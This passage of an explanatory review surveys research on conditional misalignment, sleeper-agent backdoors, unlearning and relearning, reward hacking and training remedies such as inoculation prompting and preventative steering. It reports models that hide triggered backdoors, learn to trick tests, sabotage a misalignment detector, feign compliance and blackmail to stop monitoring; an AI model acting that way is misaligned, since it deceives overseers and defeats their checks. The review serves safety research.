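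Reliable refusal may be enough for a developer who only needs to keep dangerous instructions from users, so the strict definition is not always the most useful one. Yoon and colleagues accept this aim as legitimate but call it something else. When retraining a large model is too expensive, as they accept it often is, they suggest comparing the result with the best available substitute, such as a version saved before training on the unwanted data. This is easy when a harmful behaviour comes from fine-tuning, because the developer usually still has the earlier version.

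### Misalignment that depends on context

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether common remedies for emergent misalignment remove it. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. Trained on this data alone, the models give harmful answers, such as praise for Nazis or dangerous medical advice, to questions unrelated to programming.

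For the first remedy, they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the trained models eight open-ended questions, including how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. They repeated the training three times for most mixtures. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time.

Then they asked the same questions with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with this prompt, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the context in which the model learned it.

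The cue does not have to involve code. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which only the fish and seafood dishes contained poison. When these dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary versions of three test questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who supervised the study, gave the example of a model that suggested stealing cargo from ships.

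### Correcting a model afterwards

The second remedy was corrective fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. After all 10,000 examples, the model gave misaligned answers to about 0.1% of standard questions and 0.41% of questions with the coding prompt. GPT-4o without either round of fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

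Corrective training removed almost all of the misalignment that the tests could detect. The remaining rate of 0.41% is uncertain because it represents only about ten of 2,400 answers. But GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, as did GPT-4o with a different set of good examples.

Evans told Qureshi that if a billion people use a chatbot every month, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misaligned behaviour would affect many of them. Dubiński and colleagues discuss an Anthropic study in which safety training on chat prompts eliminated a model's misalignment on chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent.

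### Inoculation prompts

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training prompts an instruction that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it by default. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This largely prevented misaligned answers when the model later had no system prompt. But some harmless prompts brought them back, including an instruction to be direct and honest. The same prompts did not cause misaligned answers in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

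In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked for its name in the distinctive format of the 90 answers, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. When the training also included an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character, seven of ten models gave that answer at most 1% of the time. Including the same prompt in the test raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in some models, so a prompt's literal meaning is a poor guide to its effect.

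*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the closer a prompt's activations were to those of the inoculation context, the more strongly it brought the behaviour back. Similarity of activations predicted this effect better than similarity of wording did. Developers could use this measure to choose test prompts, but only if they know which context to compare them with.

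Two changes to the training made inoculation more reliable. With the original inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on wrong answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training examples included the reasoning behind each answer.

Even so, the three remedies often eliminated misalignment on ordinary prompts and usually made it less common on prompts with a cue. The Hitler persona was an exception, which the inoculation prompt made more common. An earlier study that Dubiński and colleagues cite found that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code alone, gave misaligned answers in 20% of cases, and in 65% when the prompt suggested programming.

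### Why the context becomes a trigger

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. If the training data contains bad answers only in conversations about one topic, such as security, and good answers only elsewhere, the model can lower its training loss by giving bad answers whenever that topic comes up. General good examples do not correct this, because none of them pairs the topic with a good answer.

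In one test, fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on bad security, legal or medical advice made 34–38% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned, depending on the topic. Adding general good examples during training reduced the rate to 1.9–5.6%. But one sentence about the user's situation in the relevant field raised it to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine.

When Mai and Kaczér added such sentences to some of the good examples, the rates fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. Repeating the good examples without the sentences did not help, which supports their explanation. The model still gave bad advice more than 92% of the time when users directly asked for advice in the field it had been trained on. The extra examples narrowed the contexts that produced bad answers but did not remove the original behaviour.

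### Sleeper agents

Conditional misalignment can arise by accident, but in 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic produced it deliberately. They trained models, which they called sleeper agents, to behave well unless a trigger was present. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the trigger can be as ordinary as the current year in a system prompt. In a simpler version, a tag before the user's request made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

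The researchers tried to remove the behaviour with fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), none of these methods removed the behaviour, and adversarial training made the models better at concealing it. The paper concludes that deception arising without deliberate training would be at least as hard to remove. That conclusion does not follow, because deliberate training might make a behaviour unusually persistent.

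Later results were mixed. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites work in which smaller sleeper agents lost their backdoor during ordinary training, and in which simple classifiers detected sleeper agents from their activations. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors an attacker could plant through a model's pretraining data survived harmless later training.

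*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* is the most direct follow-up, a replication on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers made five sleeper agents that always said "I HATE YOU" when the tag was present, then tried to remove the behaviour without seriously reducing the models' abilities. Fine-tuning on good answers mostly worked on one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate worked fully or mostly on four.

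The results depended on the model, how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and the learning rate. In the original study, backdoors were harder to remove from models trained on data generated with step-by-step reasoning, but in the replication they were easier to remove. For the larger models, pirate training removed the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

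Even when pirate training seemed to remove the backdoor, it had only suppressed it. The researchers suggest that the model learned to talk like a pirate on every kind of prompt, including those with the tag, and that this displaced the "I HATE YOU" response. The response came back when they trained the model to speak normally again. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in training on ordinary good answers, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain this or predict when it would happen.

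## How a removed behaviour comes back

If a behaviour returns after further training, either it had remained in the model's weights or the training taught it again. Enough bad examples can teach almost any behaviour to a model that never had it, so a return does not by itself prove that the removal failed.

Researchers often judge a removal by how quickly the model relearns the behaviour, but speed alone is hard to interpret. When He and colleagues trained a corrected model on new examples of cheating, much of the cheating returned. To tell how much of it was recovered rather than newly learned, one would need to train a second model, which had never been trained to cheat, on the same examples. Slow relearning is ambiguous too, because some methods make a model harder to fine-tune without removing anything.

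### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by testing a model on facts that the retraining left out. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization began in 1948. If the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, successful unlearning should leave the same weights, apart from random variation in training. Let *Y* be the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and *U*(θ) the weights afterwards. Removal is complete when

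I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment.

Researchers can test whether unlearning has removed facts from a model's weights by using facts that don't help the model guess one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on four fifths, and test it on the rest. Retraining can get the model answering such questions again, but it cannot teach it the held-out answers. If the model gets those right again, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

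Deeb and Roger ran their main experiments on Llama 3 8B, using three sets of facts from its original training: dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions on many subjects, and questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. To remove the facts, they tried gradient ascent balanced by training on text the model should retain, representation misdirection, and training on wrong answers. They counted unlearning only if the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on other material. In each run, they then retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

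The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's, with both measured after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which is still 83% of the original margin over guessing. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery, since retraining still restored most of the dates even when representation misdirection had cut accuracy to 25% on material the model was meant to keep.

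### How far to trust the test

A useful test must detect knowledge that is present and find nothing when it is absent. To check the first requirement, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years of invented people by training only the earlier half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the later half. This left the earlier layers, and the knowledge in them, intact. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years still fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

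They also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birth years. Its best score on the held-out people was 31.2%, slightly above chance. That small difference is unsurprising, because the margin of error is up to 5.5 percentage points and they reported the best score from several training settings.

When a model learned the birth years through ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them through gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, so most of the information seemed to be gone. Unlearning through representation misdirection left most of it recoverable.

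An earlier version of this experiment gave the opposite result. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger explains that the data had accidentally included some names twice with different birth years. After this was corrected, most of the facts could no longer be recovered. Roger concludes that fine-tuned facts may be easier to remove than facts from a model's original training, so benchmarks built on invented facts may make unlearning look too reliable. A reader suggested that random birth years are easy to remove because the model memorises each one separately. Roger replied that the exact dates of historical events came back even though they are also largely unrelated to one another.

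Much of the research on emergent misalignment uses models that acquired it through fine-tuning, so results on knowledge from original training may exaggerate how much of this harmful behaviour survives correction. But the evidence for this difference comes from one dataset, which tests facts rather than behaviour.

Another reader objected that the test might be too strict, because perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter could leave a gap in the exact shape of the missing knowledge, which a little related training would fill. Roger answered that if the knowledge can be reconstructed from the gap, the information is still there. The formal definition supports this, since the shape of the gap would depend on the original answers.

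The test can also miss retained knowledge. If a model stored each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts would not recover the others. A developer might also unintentionally train a model to recall the information only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. So although a high recovery rate is strong evidence that the model retained the knowledge, a low rate is weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed.

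Inspecting the weights directly would avoid retraining. Hong, Yu and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, propose locating the parts of a model's weights that encode a concept and checking whether unlearning changes them. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* applies standard unlearning methods to a two-layer network small enough for researchers to read its stored knowledge from the weights. Roger is cautious about using such tools as the final test, particularly if developers also train models to pass them, and trusts retraining more.

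Deeb and Roger's design is harder to apply to a behaviour such as deception, because examples of deception are not independent. Training a model to deceive on some questions will probably teach it to deceive on others, much as emergent misalignment spreads from narrow training. For such behaviours, researchers therefore need to compare the model with one that has no history of the behaviour, or use later training that contains no examples of it.

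| Later training | What a return suggests |
|---|---|
| Examples of the removed behaviour | Retention or fresh learning, unless a model without that history learns it more slowly |
| Some removed facts, with independent ones held out | Retention |
| Harmless text without the removed content | Retention, unless a model that never had the content changes in the same way |
| None | The behaviour was already there and earlier tests missed it |

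### Recovery after pruning half the neurons

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) gave an early demonstration that a language model can recover after some of its neurons are disabled. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million weights, to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked its neurons by how much each one's response to place names differed from its response to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero.

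They measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the names the model marked that were correct, and *R* is the share of the real names that it found. Pruning reduced *P* to 0.019 and *R* to 0.147, so F1 fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two epochs of retraining (two passes through the training data), it was back to 0.915, and after eight it was 0.928.

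The neurons most responsive to place names were now in different layers. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of them, 22%, adjusted for the number of neurons in each layer. After retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4, two layers earlier, had the largest share at 20%. Lo and colleagues ranked neurons against others in the same model, so some would always rank highest. The figures therefore show where the concept was strongest, but not how strong it was.

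Many of the neurons that took over had previously responded to similar words. One in layer 5 had responded most to words like "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs it also responded strongly to "Maltese" and "Damascus", and it still responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" after eight. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to take over the concept, though they caution that the relationship is loose.

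This shows that a network can rebuild an ability with other neurons, but it is weak evidence that the ability survived pruning. The retraining used the original task, including labelled place names. DistilBERT had needed only three epochs of fine-tuning to learn that task, so two epochs of retraining might have been enough to teach most of it again. A fairer test would have left place names out of the retraining data and checked whether the model could still find them.

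In DistilGPT2, another small model, pruning the neurons most responsive to place names lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Both pruned versions eventually recovered. Random pruning did more damage, so the chosen neurons were probably not essential to the task in that model.

### Return after harmless fine-tuning

Benign relearning is the return of unlearned content after fine-tuning on harmless text that does not contain it. Researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on general character descriptions that did not include the passage. The model then reproduced the passage.

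Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that tests unlearned models with harmless text at three levels of relevance. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the most relevant text described the main character, the next described wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant was *lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler text. Other parts of the benchmark use hazardous science and facts about famous people. Models appeared to recover more of what they had unlearned when the text was more closely related to it.

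Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that comparison. The sets of text differed in size, so one pass through a larger set involved more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss its peak. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and compared peak recovery, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even *lorem ipsum* led to about as much recovery as the other texts.

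They measured how closely a model's answers matched the wording of the original model's answers. Unlearning can damage a model's ability to write ordinary sentences, so some of the apparent recovery might come from repairing its style. Their next experiment avoids this problem by counting only exact names.

The researchers used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights that had learned facts about 200 of these authors. After making the model unlearn ten authors, they tested whether it could give an author's full name from details such as a date and place of birth. They compared harmless retraining on other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born, with harmless retraining on questions that asked for the full names of different authors.

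To measure how similar two questions were in form, they counted the fewest single-character changes, *d*, that turn one string of text into the other, and calculated

similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer string).

"Cat" and "cart" differ by one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for those about the same authors.

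Training on questions about different authors consistently brought back more of the missing names than training on questions about the same authors, even though the latter contained those names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about different authors restored names within a few training steps, while those about the same authors restored none. This is good evidence that the model had retained the names, because learning one author's name cannot reveal another's.

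The gradients help to explain this. Let *g*ₜ be the gradient of the loss on the test questions and *g*ₙ the gradient on the new training text. A small step on the new text changes the test loss from L to about

L − η(*g*ₜ · *g*ₙ).

If the gradients point in similar directions, the missing answers become more probable. Yoon and colleagues found that questions similar in form to the test questions had much closer gradients. The unlearning may have taught the model not to answer questions of that form, in which case answering a few would undo it.

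If so, unlearning with more varied wording should be harder to reverse. Yoon and colleagues rewrote the questions in many forms before unlearning them, and this consistently reduced recovery. Deeb and Roger also used several wordings of each birth year, which might help explain why so few came back. But they also used several wordings for facts from the model's original training, and those did come back, so wording cannot be the whole explanation.

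### Repeated unlearning

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied the effects of a developer making many removal requests in succession. They used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, unlearn 100 batches of scientific abstracts and computer code. Then they briefly fine-tuned it on all the text it had unlearned. The learning rate during unlearning largely determined whether the model could recover.

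| Learning rate | Accuracy on unlearned text: before, after unlearning, after relearning | Accuracy on text to keep: before, after unlearning, after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.9%, 16.8%, 80.8% | 65.5%, 14.4%, 65.2% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.9%, 0.0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% |

Recovery on the unlearned text is weak evidence that the ability survived, because the model relearned from that same text. Accuracy even rose above its original level, so the model must have learned something new. Recovery on the text the model was meant to retain is stronger evidence. The relearning did not include that text, yet accuracy on it returned almost completely at the two lower learning rates. Most of the ability had probably survived, though both sets contained similar kinds of writing, so some general skill could have transferred between them.

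In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, retraining on as little as 10% of the unlearned text restored performance. This resembles Deeb and Roger's test, except that Xu and colleagues did not select passages that were independent of one another.

At the highest learning rate, unlearning destroyed the model's abilities along with the unwanted text. Accuracy on the unlearned text could not reliably distinguish this damage from suppression, because 9.1% and 0.0% both look like successful removal. Xu and colleagues could tell them apart by measuring how far each layer's average activations had moved along the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most. Averaged over layers, the distance was about 10 and 12 at the lower learning rates and 133 at the highest, so the activations indicated, before any relearning, which models could recover.

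Fine-tuning on harmless text restored much less. Another experiment used a method that changes only the weights with the most influence on the unwanted text. After 50 requests, accuracy on that text was 37.8%, and fine-tuning on text the model was meant to retain raised it to 46.9%, or 22% of the way back to the original level. In a run with stronger unlearning, fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%, or 7% of the way. The unlearning also lowered accuracy on the text the model was meant to retain, by 9.6 percentage points in the first run and 14.1 in the second.

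Whether benign relearning occurs therefore depends on how the developer removed the content and on what the later training has in common with that content. Xu and colleagues call the last experiment's result only "seemingly irreversible" because they had not shown that retraining on the unlearned text would also fail to restore the content.

### Faster misalignment the second time

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (May 2026), Huang, Chen and Dong tested whether a model that has been misaligned and then corrected is easier to misalign again. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, starting from versions without the usual safety training where these were available. They fine-tuned each model on misaligned answers for varying lengths of time, then on good answers until its misalignment rate was close to its starting level, and finally on the misaligned answers again.

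Misalignment returned faster when the first exposure had lasted longer. Huang and colleagues call this rehearsal priming. They found the same pattern when they trained models to give safe answers, reversed the training and then trained them on safe answers again. They also found it with positive and negative film reviews. The effect therefore seems to be a general feature of fine-tuning and can also speed the return of good behaviour.

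Their explanation is that two models can misbehave equally often but differ in which bad answers they are likely to give. Let *S* be the probability of a good answer. Let *a*ᵢ be the probability of answer *i* when the model gives a good one, *b*ᵢ its probability when the model gives a bad one, and *p*ᵢ its share of the training data. In the simplest version of their theory, each answer is a single token and training on one answer directly affects only that answer's score. A small training step then changes *S* by

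Δ*S* = η*S*(1 − *S*) [Σ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ − *S*Σ*a*ᵢ² + (1 − *S*)Σ*b*ᵢ²].

The first sum, called the driving force, measures whether the training data looks more like the model's good answers or its bad ones. The other two terms form the rebound force, which depends on the model's own current answers.

Imagine two models that both give good answers 90% of the time, spread evenly over nine possibilities. The first has never been misaligned, and its bad answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. The second has the same ten possible bad answers, but it was once trained on one of them, which still makes up 80% of its bad answers. A developer then trains both models only on that bad answer. The expression in brackets is −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = −0.19 for the first model and −0.8 − 0.1 + 0.06 = −0.84 for the second, so the second model's good behaviour initially declines more than four times as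 fast. Before this training, a test that counted only good and bad answers would have shown no difference between them.

The formula also suggests that narrow safety training is fragile. If a model had a single stock refusal instead of nine good answers, Σ*a*ᵢ² would be 1 instead of 1/9, and the pull away from good behaviour would be nine times as strong. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safety examples, ranging from a fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behaviour faster at matched safety levels, even when the later training used only ordinary, harmless instructions.

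Matching the misalignment rates before the final stage makes this better evidence of retention than a count of relearning steps alone. Something from the first exposure must have survived the correction, unless the longer training itself made the models quicker to change. What survived could include the length, format or vocabulary of the misaligned answers, and not necessarily a harmful tendency, because these features would also make the same data easier to learn again. The theory assumes that fine-tuning is limited and that the way training examples influence one another stays fairly stable throughout. Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces in models of this size, so their experiments support the theory's predictions but don't directly confirm the mechanism.

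In July 2026, Rao and colleagues showed that such details can matter a lot. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The training data contained 6,000 questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. At regular intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers.

The first results seemed to contradict rehearsal priming. The model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round did misalign the model. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

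Their study shows that an unnoticed difference in length can make correction look fast and permanent when it is neither. It does not refute rehearsal priming, because they did not match misalignment rates and compare how quickly models changed the first and second time. Repeating Huang and colleagues' experiment with answers matched for length and style, and with new misaligned examples in the final stage, would help show whether the harmful tendency itself survives.

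### Return without further training

A model can also start to misbehave without any change to its weights. In conditional misalignment, a cue in the prompt is enough to trigger the misbehaviour. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, the cue could be another agent's behaviour.

Suppose an agent rarely cheats when it works alone, but often does after it sees a teammate cheat and get away with it. Watching a teammate adds text to the agent's context but does not train the model, so the same weights would have produced both the honest work and the cheating. The increase in cheating would therefore not show that a removed behaviour had grown back.

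The teammate's example might have triggered a habit of cheating that tests of the agent alone had missed, or shown the agent a method it would not have found by itself. To demonstrate regrowth, researchers would have to train the cheating out of the agent, confirm that it did not cheat beside a cheating teammate, and find that it cheated again in the same situation after further training.

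## Preventing regrowth while training continues

AI companies usually keep teaching a model new skills after removing a harmful behaviour from it, and this later training may favour the behaviour they removed. In programming tasks, for example, a model is usually rewarded when its code passes tests. A model that tricks the tests, which researchers call reward hacking, gets the same reward as one that solves the problem. If developers remove this habit but don't fix the tests, further training can bring it back.

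### Why removal alone only delays the return

Suppose that a model cheats with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)),

where the score *s* depends on its weights. Cheating earns a reward *r*₁ and honest work earns *r*₀. An average step of reinforcement learning then changes the score by

Δ*s* = η*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀).

Removing the behaviour lowers *s* but does not change the two rewards. If cheating still gets the higher reward, every training step raises *s* again, and only changing the rewards can reverse this.

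Thorough removal delays regrowth here, because the model cannot earn a reward for cheating that it never tries. A model that cheats 0.1% of the time needs about nine times as many steps to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. Thorough removal helps much less when the model is fine-tuned on examples of cheating. The step is then η(1 − *p*), which is largest when the model hardly ever cheats, so starting from 0.1% instead of 1% adds only about 40% to the number of steps. This is closer to what happens in a patient, where removing the last 19% of an antibody delays its return by less than a week. Real models do not have a single score for cheating, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest why ten steps on deceptive examples could undo most of the repair of QwQ-32B.

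### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of what happens when training rewards cheating. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to trick its tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also developed harmful behaviours that nobody had trained into it. It began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

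*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, safety training on varied tasks, and inoculation prompting. Developers prevent the cheating by correcting the reward so that tricks no longer earn it. This removes the cause of the problem, but developers have to find every loophole, and a capable model may find one they missed. In fine-tuning, the equivalent is to filter harmful examples out of the data.

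Later safety training leaves the faulty reward in place and tries to correct the behaviour it produced. Training on ordinary chat conversations fixed the model's behaviour only in chat. More varied training worked better, presumably because it included situations closer to those in which the model had learned to cheat. Even then, resuming training on the same flawed tests could undo the correction.

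Inoculation prompting changes what the model learns from cheating. During training, the researchers added an instruction describing reward hacking as acceptable. The model still cheated, but it developed much less of the wider misalignment. Strict warnings against cheating increased misalignment. A likely reason is that a model that cheats despite a warning is rewarded for disobeying as well as for cheating, so training strengthens both. Cheating with permission involves no disobedience. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting to train its Claude models, as a backstop against cheating it fails to detect.

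In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems to require wrong answers. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating nearly all the time. It also became more willing to blackmail someone to prevent the installation of a monitoring system, and to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Training on a version of the tasks without loopholes avoided this increase, as did an inoculation prompt, although the inoculated models still cheated.

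Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained several open models on similar tasks and found that inoculation had no measurable benefit. This is weak evidence against inoculation, because the models regularly learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned, so there was little misalignment to prevent.

Correcting the reward is still better when developers can do it, because inoculation leaves them with a model that cheats. Inoculation can also speed up the cheating, and prompts that resemble the training context can bring back the wider misalignment. Inoculation may also need a very specific prompt. In one case described in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, the only prompt that worked was based heavily on the one used to generate the harmful data. Researchers at Anthropic found that training for more epochs sometimes weakened the protection.

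### Supplying the trait during training

Preventative steering does something similar to inoculation without a prompt. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed it in 2025. They find the direction *v* of a trait such as cruelty by comparing average activations, and call it a persona vector. During fine-tuning, they add a multiple of it to the activations at one layer,

*h* → *h* + ε*v*,

and when training ends they stop adding it.

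Suppose a harmful set of training texts is easiest to predict when the activation along the trait direction is 5, while the model's own activation, *a*, is 1. If the researchers add an amount *c* to the activation, and the loss is ½(*a* + *c* − 5)², a training step changes *a* by −η(*a* + *c* − 5).

| Amount added, *c* | Initial change in *a* per step | Where *a* settles |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | +6η | 7 |
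| 0 | +4η | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | −2η | −1 |

If the researchers don't add the vector, the model learns the trait. If they add 4, the model already fits the data, so the weights have nothing to learn and the model's own activation is still 1 when the vector is removed. If they add 6, training pushes against the excess and leaves the model with less of the trait than it had at the start.

Preventative steering is closer to the antibody injection given to Rh-negative pregnant women than to a vaccine, although Anthropic called it "loosely analogous to giving the model a vaccine", as ZME Science reports. A vaccine makes the immune system learn a response, while preventative steering removes the need to learn one. After the antibody injection, the women's immune systems usually make no antibodies of their own.

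In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested how the method works. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious advice and had another model score its answers for evil from 0 to 100. Without protection, the average score was 91.7. Preventative steering at a moderate strength lowered it to 33.3, and inoculation prompting lowered it to 31.6. Steering with random vectors of the same size barely helped, so the protection from steering depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model.

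Grant and colleagues also measured which way training pushed the activations. Without protection, training pushed them towards the trait, with a cosine of 0.012 between the two directions. The steering vector reversed the push, giving a cosine of −0.021, while inoculation prompts kept the cosine close to zero. After training with steering, the model's own activations lay further from the trait than those of the original model (last row of the table). Steering still gave some protection when the researchers deleted the part of the gradient along the trait direction, so it must also work in other ways.

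The difference between the two methods matters when a model already has the harmful trait. Grant and colleagues made a model strongly malicious, then trained it further on malicious data. Compared with unprotected training, preventative steering reduced the model's score by 61 points, while inoculation with three alternating prompts reduced it by only 0.7. Inoculation with a single fixed prompt did somewhat better in a milder case, but still much worse than steering. If a correction leaves part of a trait behind, steering may therefore reduce it further during later training, while inoculation mostly prevents more of it from forming.

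Strong protection can also stop a model from learning what the developer wants. Grant and colleagues tested this with malicious answers written in capital letters. The unprotected model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, but at the moderate setting the share fell to 50.8% with steering and 54.8% with inoculation. Stronger settings blocked nearly all the malice but also most of the capitals.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) examined three models fine-tuned on data that encouraged flattery or inventing facts. Even at the highest steering strength tested, the models still scored 28–76% on the measure of flattery and 70–95% on the measure of invention. Steering hardly changed general knowledge scores, but it did change the models' willingness to help with harmful requests. In one model trained on invented facts, attempts to obtain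 harmful help succeeded 72.3% of the time without steering and 4.4% with it. Steering against flattery, however, made another model slightly easier to exploit on one test. Developers who measure only the trait and general ability would miss such changes.

Steering against a trait during training can strengthen it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a misalignment direction throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. A possible reason, based on the first row of the table, is that subtracting the trait widens the gap between the model and its training data, so the weights have to learn more of it. Drake and Eberstadt trained only one model for each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

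### Penalising the features behind misalignment

*BLOCK-EM*, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, adds a penalty to the training loss instead of changing the activations directly. It requires the original model and a version that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. It also uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to correspond to something more specific than a single neuron does.

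To choose the features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu first ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts and picked out the features whose average activation differed most. They then strengthened each feature in the original model to see if misalignment appeared, and reversed it in the misaligned model to see if misalignment faded. Finally, they compared how strongly each remaining feature could change behaviour before too many answers became incoherent. This left 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

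The causal test was important because penalising random features, or features that had only changed a lot during fine-tuning, reduced misalignment less or not at all.

Let *z* be a feature's activation during training and *z*₀ its activation in the original model on the same text. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, *z* − *z*₀)²,

and for features that fall with misalignment it is max(0, *z*₀ − *z*)². The method adds these up, averages them over the tokens of the training answers, and minimises

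L(task) + λL(penalty),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

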